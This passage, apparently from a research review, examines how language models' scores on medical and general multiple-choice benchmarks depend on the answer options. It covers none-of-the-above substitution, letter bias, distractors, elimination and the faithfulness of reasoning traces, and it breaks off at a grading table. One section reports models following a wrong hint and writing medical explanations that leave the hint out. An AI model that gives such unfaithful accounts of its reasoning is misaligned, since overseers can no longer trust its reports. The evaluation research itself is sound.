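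Clues in the options did not produce large gaps between multiple-choice and free-text scores in this study, although the three models typically scored 40% to 50% from the options alone, higher than GPT-4o did in FreeMedQA. A model that can already write most of the answers has few questions left on which those clues could help.

Newer models probably know more medicine, but the grading was also more generous than in CRAFT-MD. One model matched each free-text answer to the closest of the original options. If none fitted, a second model decided whether the answer was a valid alternative, which would count as correct. For example, on a question about treating itchy eyes, GPT-5-mini suggested antihistamine drops such as olopatadine. Olopatadine was not an option, but the matching model chose ketotifen, a different drug of the same type.

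Another question depended on a picture of a patient's nails, which GPT-5-mini never received. The model guessed iron-deficiency anaemia. This matched none of the options, but the second model accepted it as reasonable given the missing picture. That judgment may be fair, but it gives credit for a guess that a multiple-choice test would have marked wrong.

The second step can explain only part of the difference from earlier studies. At most 10% of answers on each dataset failed to match an option. Even if the second model had accepted all of these answers and a stricter grader would have rejected them all, GPT-5-mini's gap would grow from about 5 points to about 15, which is less than half of GPT-4's gap on the CRAFT-MD vignettes.

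The first step is harder to assess. Its matches agreed with those of human annotators on 95.5% of a sample of 300 answers, but the annotators were checking which option an answer resembled most. An incomplete answer could match the correct option without being good enough to count as correct by itself. The matching model was also instructed to prefer the most "medically correct" option when several were similar, which could have caused some doubtful answers to be counted as correct.

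In the study's strangest result, three small models (about 4 to 8 billion parameters) scored roughly 70% to 72% in free text but 63% to 65% with options. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that distractors confuse small models and that multiple choice underestimates them. Distractors can mislead a model, but generous matching may also explain the result. In CRAFT-MD, by contrast, two small models scored 23 and 42 points lower without options, on questions drawn mostly from MedQA. Those models were older, so the two results don't directly conflict. Grading the same answers by both methods would show how much of the reversal comes from the matching.

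The filter for ambiguous questions was also lenient. GPT-4.1 rewrote the questions for free text and was supposed to reject any that would become vague or have several correct answers. It kept 1,259 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions (99%), whereas the physicians in the US licensing study kept 71 of 100. Some ambiguous questions must have remained, and accepting valid alternatives would have reduced how much they lowered free-text scores.

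Memorisation could also make the gap between the formats look smaller, since it helps a model in both. When shown only the options for one question, GPT-5-mini wrote that it was recalling a MedQA question with those options, and it picked the correct one.

None of these same-question medical studies includes a model released in 2026. Multiple-choice leaderboards cannot replace such studies, and MedQA now barely separates the best models. In April 2026, the top three scores on Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) leaderboard were all between 96% and 97%, and the company had stopped testing new models on it. For models that score this high with options, the size of the format gap depends almost entirely on how many questions they can answer correctly without options.

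## Experiments that change the answer options

Researchers can also test how much a model depends on the answer options by changing them while keeping the question and the medical facts the same. If the score then falls, the new options must have caused it. The most common edit is none-of-the-above substitution, which replaces the correct answer with an option saying that no other option is correct. Other edits move the correct answer to a different letter, change the labels or add distractors.

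### Removing the familiar answer

One MedQA question describes a three-week-old boy whose left forefoot turns inward but straightens when the doctor tickles it. The task is to choose the most appropriate next step from a foot abduction brace, arthrodesis (surgery to fuse the joints), reassurance, and capsulotomy (surgery to release the joints). The correct answer is reassurance, because a foot this flexible usually corrects itself.

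A model can find the correct answer, reassurance, by association. When Cocchieri and colleagues showed GPT-5-mini the four options without the question, it linked the brace to clubfoot and reassurance to a flexible foot, then chose reassurance. If "None of the other answers" replaces "Reassurance", this association no longer leads to any option, and the model has to reject the brace and both operations. If models pick the least incorrect option, as Wang and colleagues hypothesize, the model would probably choose the brace because it is the least drastic.

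*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) made this substitution in 100 MedQA questions. A clinician checked each one, and the researchers kept the 68 on which "None of the other answers" was the correct choice. Six models answered both versions, with instructions to reason step by step. The last column below is a rough calculation from the published counts.

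| Model | Original | With "None" as key | Drop (points) | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 | 2 to 16 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 | 7 to 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 | 16 to 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 | 23 to 45 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 | 25 to 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 | 27 to 50 |

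If *d* is the drop as a fraction, and no question went from wrong to right, the standard error is √(*d*(1 − *d*)/68). For Llama this is 0.059, which gives an interval of 38 ± 12 points. Any question that a model got right only in the changed version would widen the interval. The published intervals are about as wide, but every bound is a multiple of 1/74, as if they came from 74 questions rather than 68. The paper's text also assigns three of the drops to different models than its table does. The figures here follow the table, whose counts are consistent.

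The study's 68 questions are too few to rank the four models that lost the most accuracy, but enough to distinguish DeepSeek-R1 from the bottom three. Both reasoning models lost less accuracy than the others.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the questions would have kept its score, so a drop suggests pattern matching. That conclusion holds only if "None" is no harder to choose than any other correct answer.

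### Larger tests and a comparison with people

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, tried the substitution on 16 models with 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 university-entrance questions that had never been public. They report each drop as a percentage of the original score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 40% on MMLU in English, so they report its 46-point drop as 53%. Calculated the same way, its drop in Bedi and colleagues' study was 30%. One possible reason for the difference is that Sánchez Salido and colleagues did not ask models to reason step by step.

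The average drop was 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private questions. Models can't have memorised the unpublished private questions, so memorisation probably explains only a small part of the loss. The published version, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports "partial contamination effects" and little difference between English and Spanish. It also reports that recent reasoning models lost much less than others, and that model size was a poor predictor of the loss. On MMLU in English, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 72% to 60%, while GPT-3.5 fell from 66% to 9%.

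*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU. The average score fell from 73.8% to 35.0% when "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, but only to 67.4% when it replaced a wrong one. The phrase therefore lowers scores only a little when the correct answer is still listed.

People also do worse when "None" is correct. Tam and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8%. The students lost about half as many percentage points as the models, although they answered different questions. Few examiners would conclude from a 20-point drop that their students had not been reasoning, so a drop of this kind is weak evidence that a model isn't reasoning.

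Models lost more than three times as much in business ethics as in college mathematics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question first and then find that no option matches it, but in business ethics it has to evaluate each option and may accept a wrong one as good enough.

### Why models avoid "None"

After the substitution, six of the 16 models that Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested scored below 25% on MMLU in English, which is the score expected from blind guessing. The lowest scored 3%. Poor reasoning can bring a score down to chance, but scores far below chance mean that the models were avoiding the substituted option.

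Cocchieri and colleagues found the same avoidance when they hid the question, so the models could not reason about the patient. When "None" was the correct answer, GPT-5-mini chose it 5.4% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.2% and GPT-OSS-120B 16.0%. The researchers prompted the models to recall the answer from their training, where "None" would rarely have been correct.

The option's wording also affects the score. Tam and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose the correct option 32.3% of the time when it was worded "None of the above" and 13.4% when it was worded "Answer not found", although the two phrases mean the same thing here and require the same medical or factual knowledge.

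Avoiding "None" can even be sensible for a test-taker that is often wrong. Suppose "None" is correct in one in ten of the questions that offer it. The test-taker's unaided answer is right 60% of the time, and when it is wrong, it is missing from the list half the time. Of all these questions, 8% will be ones where its answer is missing and "None" is correct, and 18% will be ones where its answer is missing and "None" is wrong. When it can't find its answer, it should therefore usually doubt its own work and choose another option. If its unaided answer is right 90% of the time, the figures become 9.5% and 4.5%, and "None" is the better choice. This may partly explain why weaker models lose so much.

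Tam and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions to test whether models could learn to choose "None". Only one copy's training included questions with "None" as an option, which was correct in some questions and wrong in others.

| Test questions | Trained without "None" | Trained with "None" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary options | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| "None" is the key | 28.5% | 57.7% |
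| "None" is a distractor | 64.1% | 54.7% |

Training doubled the score on questions where "None" was correct but left the ordinary score almost unchanged. Before training, the model apparently had the knowledge to answer many of these questions but tended not to choose "None". Some of the gain came from choosing "None" more often, which lowered its score by 9 points on questions where that option was wrong. But the average of the last two rows rose from 46% to 56%, so the model also became better at identifying when "None" was correct.

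That trade-off exposes a weakness in tests where "None" is always correct, such as the 68 medical questions. A model that chose "None" every time would score 100% without any medical knowledge. Raman and colleagues avoided this by making "None" correct on only a quarter of their questions.

Training to be helpful may contribute to the avoidance. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, in *Wait, that’s not an option*, gave models arithmetic and medical questions with no valid answer among the options. Models trained this way often picked an invalid option. Base models, which had not had this training, were better at refusing, and larger base models refused more often than smaller ones.

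The problem persists in newer models. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and difficult *JAMA* cases that ask "What would you do next?" When the correct answer was missing from the *JAMA* options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time and a wrong answer otherwise. When the last option was "I don't know", it chose that only 25% of the time, and when it was "I need assistance", 20%.

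Guo and colleagues conclude that models avoid admitting uncertainty, but their three options differ in meaning. Confidence that the listed treatments are wrong could lead a model to choose "None" but not to answer that it doesn't know. Tam and colleagues' rewordings are better evidence that phrasing alone matters, because they kept the meaning the same.

Reasoning probably still accounts for some of the drop. Asking the 17 models to reason step by step raised their use of "None" by an average of 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the *JAMA* cases, although it hardly improved their ordinary accuracy. The substitution therefore measures both skill at rejecting wrong answers and willingness to say that all the options are wrong.

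### Questions left without a clear answer

Removing the correct answer can also make a question unfair. Tam and colleagues cite an MMLU question that asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus". Without it, "an embryo" is a reasonable choice because it is the stage just before. A question about needle sizes has the same problem, since the next size becomes the best one available.

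Many medical questions ask for the "most appropriate" treatment or the "most likely" diagnosis. A reader could fairly take this to mean the best option listed, even if a better one is missing. In the question about the baby's foot, a brace is arguably the most appropriate of the three remaining treatments.

A clinician rejected 32 of the 100 changed questions in Bedi and colleagues' study. The larger studies screened less carefully. Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o, whose judgments matched those of human annotators on 72.4% of a sample, decide which questions were suitable. Sánchez Salido and colleagues' program removed only questions whose options already included a phrase such as "all of the above". Some of the drop in both larger studies must come from questions with no clear answer.

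Two studies tested Llama 3.3 70B on MedQA, so comparing them gives an estimate of the effect of unfair questions. The model's score fell 38 points on the 68 questions that the clinician had approved. Cocchieri and colleagues made nearly the same substitution in 1,259 MedQA questions without such a check, and the score fell 41 points, from 83.1% to 41.7%. If a third of those questions were unfair and Llama had failed all of them, the score would have fallen about 53 points. Unfair questions therefore seem to add little to the drop. The larger sample also narrows the interval around the drop to about 3 points either side.

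The changed *JAMA* questions are less certain to be fair, because Guo and colleagues describe no clinical check of them, and doctors could reasonably take several different next steps. If a third of the cases were unfair and GPT-5.2 never chose "None" on them, it would have chosen "None" on about three-quarters of the fair ones.

### Seven versions of the same question

ReMedQA, a benchmark by Cocchieri and colleagues, tests whether a model keeps its answer when the format changes. Each of its 3,154 questions has seven versions: the original, five with changed options or instructions, and one in free text.

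Two measures summarise the results. ReCon is the share of questions on which all seven responses correspond to the same original option, whether or not it is correct. ReAcc is the share on which all seven are correct. The table shows five of the 11 models. MedGemma 4B is a small model that Google adapted for medicine.

| Version | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.3 70B | MedGemma 4B |
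|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 88.9% | 87.1% | 82.4% | 64.6% |
| Key always in position D | 90.1% | 88.3% | 86.4% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Options without letters | 89.3% | 86.0% | 83.6% | 81.1% | 60.1% |
| Roman numerals for letters | 80.8% | 89.0% | 81.8% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Pick the three wrong options | 90.1% | 82.2% | 86.0% | 73.8% | 40.7% |
| "None" as the key | 64.1% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
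| Free text | 85.8% | 84.6% | 83.3% | 79.9% | 69.9% |
| ReCon | 62.8% | 50.7% | 61.2% | 39.8% | 6.2% |
| ReAcc | 58.0% | 45.6% | 54.1% | 35.8% | 3.3% |

GPT-5-mini answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but only 58% correctly in all seven versions (its ReAcc). Cocchieri and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that a model can have high accuracy but unreliable knowledge. However, ReAcc can't exceed a model's lowest score on any single version. GPT-5-mini's lowest was 64%, on the version where "None" is the correct answer, so that version accounts for most of the gap. Without it, the model's ReAcc rises to 72% and its ReCon to 83%. Both are still well below 91%, but much of what they measure is the same reluctance to choose "None".

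This reluctance also changes how the models rank. With all seven versions, MedGemma has a lower ReAcc than Gemma 3 4B, the general model it is based on (3.3% against 6.3%). Without the "None" version, it has a higher one (24.9% against 20.8%). MediPhi, a medical model with 3.8 billion parameters, also scores below its general counterpart with all seven versions and above it without the "None" version. The study's third medical model scores above its general counterpart in both cases. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may teach models to assume that one of the options must be correct.

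GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 52% on the medical parts of MMLU with the questions hidden. The prompt told them to recall the answers, so these scores combine memory with clues in the options, and some correct answers were lucky. For example, one hidden question asked how long alginate, a dental material, takes to set. GPT-5-mini guessed that the question was about how long a muscle relaxant lasts, and its answer of 3 to 4 minutes matched the answer key by chance. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that twelve current models could also partly reconstruct hidden medical questions from their options.

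All six small models scored higher in free text than on the original questions, though lenient answer matching may explain part of the gain. Cocchieri and colleagues think multiple-choice tests understate small models' ability, and the version that asks for the three wrong options provides separate evidence for this. Naming the wrong options requires the same medical knowledge as naming the right one, yet MedGemma's score fell by 24 points. Small models evidently struggle with some instructions about options even when they know the medicine.

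### Preferences for a letter or position

A model may favour an option because it is labelled A or comes first, regardless of its content. In cueing by content, by contrast, something about the option's wording or meaning leads the model to choose it. Researchers can distinguish the two by shuffling the options. In the lithium question, a model that favours the letter C chooses vasopressin when it is option C and insulin when insulin is moved there, whereas a model that chooses vasopressin because of its wording keeps choosing it under any letter.

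As with the Ukrainian legal questions, a model's preference for one letter can raise its score on medical benchmarks. In the MedMCQA questions usually used for testing, A is correct 32.2% of the time and D 19.7%, so a program that always answered A would score about 7 points above chance. D is also the least common correct answer in MedQA, which is why Cocchieri and colleagues moved every correct answer to D.

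Moving the correct answers to option D hardly affected the large models. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B each lost less than a point, and Llama 3.3 70B gained 1.5. Small models lost up to about 5 points on average, and MediPhi lost 8.5 on MedMCQA. Letter preference therefore causes modest error on these tests, far too little to explain the effect of "None".

Option order can matter more when a model lacks the information it needs. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, Gu and colleagues reordered the options of the 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians had judged impossible without the image. GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0% without the images but rose from 66.3% to 70.9% with them. These are net changes of only ten and eight questions, so they may be partly noise.

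Shuffling the options, or averaging a model's score over several orders, removes the advantage a model gets when the letter it favours happens to be the correct one. It doesn't remove cues in the content of the options, such as length, because the longest option is still the longest in any position. A model that follows such a cue will give the same answer in every order and so appear reliable.

### Adding more or harder distractors

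Another fix is to make the wrong options harder to reject. To do this, *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives ten options for each of 2,455 text questions from US licensing and specialist exams. Another 2,005 questions with images have only five options each, because it is harder to add options that depend on an image.

The researchers began with 37,543 questions. They had records of how people had answered most of these, and used the records to remove the easier questions. They also had eight models attempt the questions and discarded any that one of the weaker models answered correctly on all four attempts. From the remaining questions, they removed distractors that few people had chosen, keeping the key and at least two distractors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reworded the questions and wrote new distractors. Licensed physicians reviewed the results, correcting most of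 the errors they found and deleting 223 questions.

Removing distractors that nobody chooses is sensible, since they only make elimination easier. But distractors that mislead medical candidates may not mislead a model. Up to seven of the nine distractors in a text question could be machine-written, and in MMLU-Pro the mixture of human-written keys and machine-written distractors appears to reveal answers. Zuo and colleagues told the models to match the style of the original options, and the physicians' review should have caught factual errors, but a classifier might still be able to tell the new options from the old. MedXpertQA also changes the questions, so we can't tell how much of a model's lower score on it comes from the extra distractors.

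Guo and colleagues isolated that effect by giving models the same questions with one, two or three of the original distractors. Accuracy fell with each added distractor, but some of the fall came from fewer lucky guesses. If a model knows some answers and guesses blindly on the rest, going from two distractors to three should lower accuracy half as much as going from one to two, however many answers it knows.

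| Model and benchmark | Loss from one to two distractors | Loss from two to three distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MedQA | 14 points | 7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MedQA | 7 points | 4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, *JAMA* cases | 14 points | 7.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, *JAMA* cases | 10 points | 7.1 points |

The first three rows fit this pattern closely, so adding distractors may have achieved little more than correcting the scores for guessing would have. In the last row, the third distractor lowered the score by about 2 points more than expected from guessing. It probably drew the larger model away from some correct answers, as a harder distractor is meant to do.

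## Evidence from reasoning traces and model internals

Changing a question or its options shows how much a model's score depends on them, but not how the model uses them. To study this, researchers have examined reasoning traces, which are the steps a model writes out before it answers, and the values it computes internally while choosing an answer letter.

### What models write when they can't see the question

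In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Nishant Balepur, Atrey Desai and Rachel Rudinger tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. They gave the models either the whole question or only its options, and had them answer both with and without written reasoning. Some models, such as GPT-5, were built to reason, while others, such as Command R, wrote out their reasoning only when prompted to.

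Reasoning before answering significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models were given the whole question (the paper's introduction gives 27), and in 15 when they were given only the options. The options-only gains were mostly small. On ARC, GPT-5 Mini rose from 46.4% to 52.9% and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 43.3% to 44.4%. Setting GPT-5 Mini to reason for longer produced longer traces but barely improved its options-only accuracy.

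Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models scored well above other models on options-only tests, but they were comparing different models. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested the same model with reasoning on and off and found a smaller effect. This suggests that much of the lead came from what the reasoning models knew or how developers had trained them, and less from the reasoning itself.

The researchers then read 180 options-only traces for ARC questions, half of which led to right answers and half to wrong ones. The traces came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B. They found five strategies:

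- Recalling facts. A trace picks out an option that is true whatever the question was, such as a statement that living things need energy to survive.
- Eliminating. It rejects an option as false, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass.
- Spotting patterns. It sorts the options by some property they share or lack.
- Inferring the question. It guesses what the examiner asked, then answers that.
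- Using a shallow cue. One trace chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

A single trace often combines several of these. One model saw only the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, and its trace went through these steps:

1. It grouped the options. Oil and coal are fossil fuels, trees are living things and aluminum is a metal.
2. It looked for the odd one out and found two candidates. Trees are the only renewable resource, and aluminum is the only inorganic one.
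3. It thought of a question to suit each candidate, asking which option is renewable or which is a metal.
4. It judged that schools ask about renewable resources more often, and chose trees.

The choice was correct, and the researchers present the trace as an example of recovering the original question. The first two steps require knowledge of materials, but the last step, which settled the answer, requires only a sense of what teachers tend to ask.

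When the model tried to reconstruct the question on ARC, its guess meant the same as the original in 83% of the cases where it answered correctly and 9% of those where it didn't. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. None of the guesses matched the original word for word, which is mild evidence against memorisation, though the researchers can't rule it out. Traces that used shallow cues had about half the odds of success of those that didn't on ARC, and such cues made no significant difference on MMLU.

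The same three models still recalled facts, eliminated options and named patterns in their traces when they could see the question. Shallow cues appeared mostly as a check after the model had solved the problem, such as a remark that some of the listed speeds were too fast for a turtle.

*No Question, No Passage, No Problem*, a 2025 workshop paper, tried to identify the strategy models use to answer from the options alone. Models took reading-comprehension tests with both the passage and the question removed, and they still beat the majority baseline on five benchmarks. The researchers then made the models either discard distractors one at a time or invent a passage that would justify an option. Both procedures gave about the same accuracy as simply asking for an answer, which the paper interprets as a sign of genuine reasoning. This is weak evidence about what models do without such instructions,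 because two different procedures matched the ordinary score and the match can't show which of them, if either, the models normally use.

### Whether the working produced the answer

All of this assumes that the traces are faithful, meaning that they describe how the model reached its answer. But a model could choose an option for some other reason and then write a plausible justification.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger ran three checks on their reasoning traces. Models usually gave the same answer with or without written reasoning. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could identify from a trace which option the model had picked. When the researchers altered the options of 42 questions, for example by listing the right answer twice or replacing it with "banana", the models always changed their answer or mentioned the oddity. The traces passed all three checks, but a justification written after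 the fact could also pass the first two, so the researchers treat the traces as "soft evidence".

A better test is to change the detail behind the reason stated in a trace. One question asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, reasoning that the other objects belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle as the new odd one out, which was wrong. So the stated reason seems to have been the real one, at least in this case.

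Traces look less reliable when a model discusses a full medical question. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one experiment, they added a line to the prompt naming one option as correct. When that option was wrong, the models still chose it 74% to 85% of the time.

| Model | Followed the wrong hint | Fall in accuracy (points) | Mentioned the hint |
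|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

The models' use of the hint is unsurprising, since they are trained to rely on what users tell them. It matters more that two of the three wrote medical explanations that left out the hint, the most influential line in the prompt. The program that searched the explanations for mentions of the hint could have missed subtle ones, but it is unlikely to have missed most of them.

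This result seems to conflict with the tampering test, in which models always reacted to the change or mentioned it. The results may differ because a model in an options-only test can discuss only the options, while a patient's history provides plenty of clinical facts to defend almost any answer.

The study's other main finding was that only about 10% of reasoning steps affected the answer, but this figure may understate how many steps the model used. Each step had to quote the words of the question it relied on. Afolabi and colleagues blacked out one quotation at a time in the question, without editing the written reasoning, and asked again to see whether the answer changed. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could rely on all of them and still answer correctly with one missing.

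The paper also reports that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, but this compares two rates with very different bases. ChatGPT-5 answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly, so its rate of "rescued" answers is calculated from only eight questions. Its overall accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when text was missing. In a third experiment, giving the models three examples in which the right answer was always B had little effect, and they wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of questions.

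Models sometimes choose the right answer despite faulty reasoning. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) sorted responses in which the answer, the reasoning or both were faulty. On one set of true-or-false questions, about 96% of the faulty responses from Gemma, one of Google's open models, had the right answer but wrong reasoning. Some models gave their answer first and wrote the reasoning afterwards. With only two options, a model can easily be right by luck, but a score based only on final answers would count every response with a right answer and wrong reasoning as a success.

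A reasoning trace can show that a model used the answer options if the trace describes this and a follow-up test confirms it. But a trace can't show that the model didn't use the options, because the choice may have depended heavily on them even when the trace mentions only the patient's symptoms.

### How well models eliminate

Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) tested elimination directly in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*. They cut questions down to two options and asked models to name either the right one or the wrong one. These tasks are logically equivalent, so a consistent model should do equally well on both.

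None of the seven models identified wrong options as reliably as right ones. On ARC, when the models wrote out their reasoning, GPT-3.5 picked the right option 94.8% of the time when asked for it, but the wrong option only 85.5% of the time when asked for that. For LLaMA-2 13B, the figures were 83.2% and 57.9%. Without written reasoning, LLaMA-2 13B named the wrong option only 26.6% of the time, far below chance. It was mostly naming the right option instead, so it evidently had much of the knowledge but failed to follow the instruction. Some of the written explanations showed the same failure. Asked to rule out an option for a question about molecules without a carbon–nitrogen bond, one model correctly explained that carbohydrates contain no nitrogen, then rejected "carbohydrate", the correct answer.

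Small errors of this kind accumulate when a model eliminates several options in turn. LLaMA-2 70B answered 78.2% of five-option commonsense questions correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and chose an answer directly, but only 66.2% when it first had to discard three options one by one.

The best models of late 2025 have nearly closed this gap. Under the elimination scoring in *Check The Scoreboard*, which gives partial credit, a model could match its ordinary accuracy simply by ruling out everything except the answer it would have given. A lower score means that it left distractors standing or rejected an option it would otherwise have chosen. On MMLU, the results were:

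| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Elimination score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.2% | 83.1% |
| Command R+ | 75.1% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.4% | 14.2% |

Llama scored so low mainly because it hardly eliminated any options. GPT-5-mini and the small MedGemma showed a similar divide on the medical questions that asked for the three wrong options.

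On the harder SuperGPQA, Gemini 3 Flash had an elimination score of 76.0% and an ordinary accuracy of 67.3%. The elimination score can be higher because it gives partial credit. The model could apparently rule out many of the distractors on questions where it could not settle on the right answer, and the correction for guessing does not remove this kind of partial knowledge.

Small open models still do worse when they have to eliminate wrong options. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, asked models to match photographs to written descriptions. On photographs of birds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.9% when it chose a description directly and 52.8% when it had to reject three. The researchers had hoped that elimination would reduce the models' bias toward long options, but concluded that it increased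 the bias. Their figures only partly support this, since Qwen depended less on length when it eliminated options, while InternVL 2.5, the other model they tested, mostly depended on it more.

### From an answer's content to its letter

After working out the answer to a multiple-choice question, a model still has to produce the matching letter. Language models process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, units called attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and the last layer's output determines the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

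One simple explanation is that the model scores each option when it reaches the end of that option. Attention heads would then find the option with the highest score and copy its letter. Some researchers report finding such a score inside models. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because a model can use only the text it has already processed. If the prompt lists the options before the question, the model can't score each option as it processes it. Nor can it score the first option in a question such as "Which of these two drugs acts for longer?" until the second one appears.

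An informal analysis of Llama 3 models tested the account by comparing prompts that put the question before the options with prompts that put it after them. The 70-billion-parameter chat version answered 98.6% of easy ARC questions correctly with the question first and 91.8% with it last. The attention heads that contributed most directly to the correct letter were nearly the same in both orders, and this was also true of two smaller models on simpler tasks. The models therefore seem to use one mechanism for both orders. When the question comes last, that mechanism can't be scoring each option as the model reads it, because the model hasn't yet seen the question.

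The analysis has several acknowledged limits. It covers a single family of models and measures only the direct contribution of each head, so a score could still act through other parts of the network or feed into the same heads. Models might also use such a score as a supplement in some cases. More importantly for cueing, the analysis used only tasks on which the model was at least 90% accurate in both orders, and one of them just asked which option was a given word. It therefore shows how a model reports an answer it is sure of, but shows much less about how it chooses when it is unsure, which is when the options help most.

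In a study of uncertain cases, Atabuzzaman and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the options so that the correct description was either shorter or longer than the others. Without species names in the options, GPT-4o itself scored 45.2% on birds when the correct description was the short one and 92.8% when it was the long one. It scored 62.8% when all the descriptions were short, so long distractors lowered its score by about 18 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.5% on short correct descriptions whether the distractors were long or short, so long distractors had no net effect on it, but its score also rose, to 80.0%, when the correct description was the long one. Part of that rise is legitimate, because a longer description gives more details to check against the photograph.

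To see where the preference for long options arises, the researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200 bird questions with a short correct option. They applied the model's final output step to each layer, which gives the letter the model would have chosen had it stopped there. In the early layers, all four letters were about equally likely. From layer 14 onwards, long distractors had the highest probability on average, and by about layer 24 the choice was usually fixed. The model got 144 of the 200 questions wrong.

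The experiment shows a surface pattern influencing the choice while the model has both the question and the image, which an options-only test can't show. The researchers go further and conclude that late layers suppress visual evidence that the early layers already contain. But if every letter starts near 25%, the early layers may not have reached an answer yet. When the researchers let the early layers overrule the final one wherever the two disagreed in a way related to length, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 45.5% on questions with a short correct option, but fell from 93.4% to 24.7% on questions with a long one, about what guessing would give.

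### Is elimination a shortcut?

Raman and colleagues count any benefit from the options, beyond lucky guesses, as exploitation. In their view, elimination inflates scores because a model gets credit for an answer it could not have produced without seeing the options. All but one of the reasoning models they tested scored above 80% on PIQA, a two-option test about everyday physical tasks, when shown only the options.

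Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that such success is not always a flaw. Rejecting a false option takes knowledge, often the knowledge the question was written to test. A model can reject a PIQA option without seeing the question when the option describes a method that would never work, but recognizing this requires some knowledge of the physical world. Doctors also work by exclusion when they list the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms (a differential diagnosis) and rule them out one at a time.

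Doctors also rule out diagnoses, but they have to come up with the possible diagnoses themselves. Suppose a model, working from the stem alone, includes the right diagnosis among its candidates for 70% of patients, and picks it 85% of the time when it is included. In free text, the model will be right for 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% of patients. In multiple choice, the examiner has already listed the right diagnosis, so the model scores 85% if the examiner's distractors are about as hard to rule out as its own wrong candidates. The formats would then differ by 25.5 points even if the model had a sound medical reason for every rejection and never used a surface pattern.

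So elimination can be real reasoning and still inflate a score, by an amount that depends on what the score is meant to measure. The 85% is the relevant figure if a hospital wants a model to choose among three treatments a doctor has already proposed. For diagnosing a new patient, it is 59.5%, because for 30% of patients the model would never have included the right disease among its candidates.

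A test-taker can also assume that one of the listed options is right, but a doctor must be ready to find that no candidate fits. Models are much weaker at this, as the tests with "None" as the correct answer showed. Some of what looks like elimination is therefore a choice of the least bad option, which works only when one of the options is right.

Models sometimes list the right answer among several candidates but fail to choose one, as GPT-4 did on many of the patient-management questions in the UK exam study. It had found the right answer without help, and seeing the options led it to commit to that answer. In such cases, multiple-choice testing doesn't detect the model's indecision, and a strict free-text grader gives no credit for recognizing the right answer as a possibility. Asking a model for a ranked list of candidates before showing it any options would let the grader record separately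 whether the list included the right answer and whether the model put it first.

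## Studies that compare automatic graders with human graders

A free-text score depends on the grader as well as on the model being tested. Researchers check how reliable an automatic grader is by having people grade the same answers and measuring how often the grades agree.

### One answer graded in several ways

Suppose the reference answer to the lithium question is "Her kidneys have stopped responding to vasopressin". One model writes "She has become resistant to antidiuretic hormone", which means the same thing. Another writes "Her kidneys have stopped responding to aldosterone", which is wrong.

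| Method | What the grader checks | Paraphrase (right) | Aldosterone answer (wrong) |
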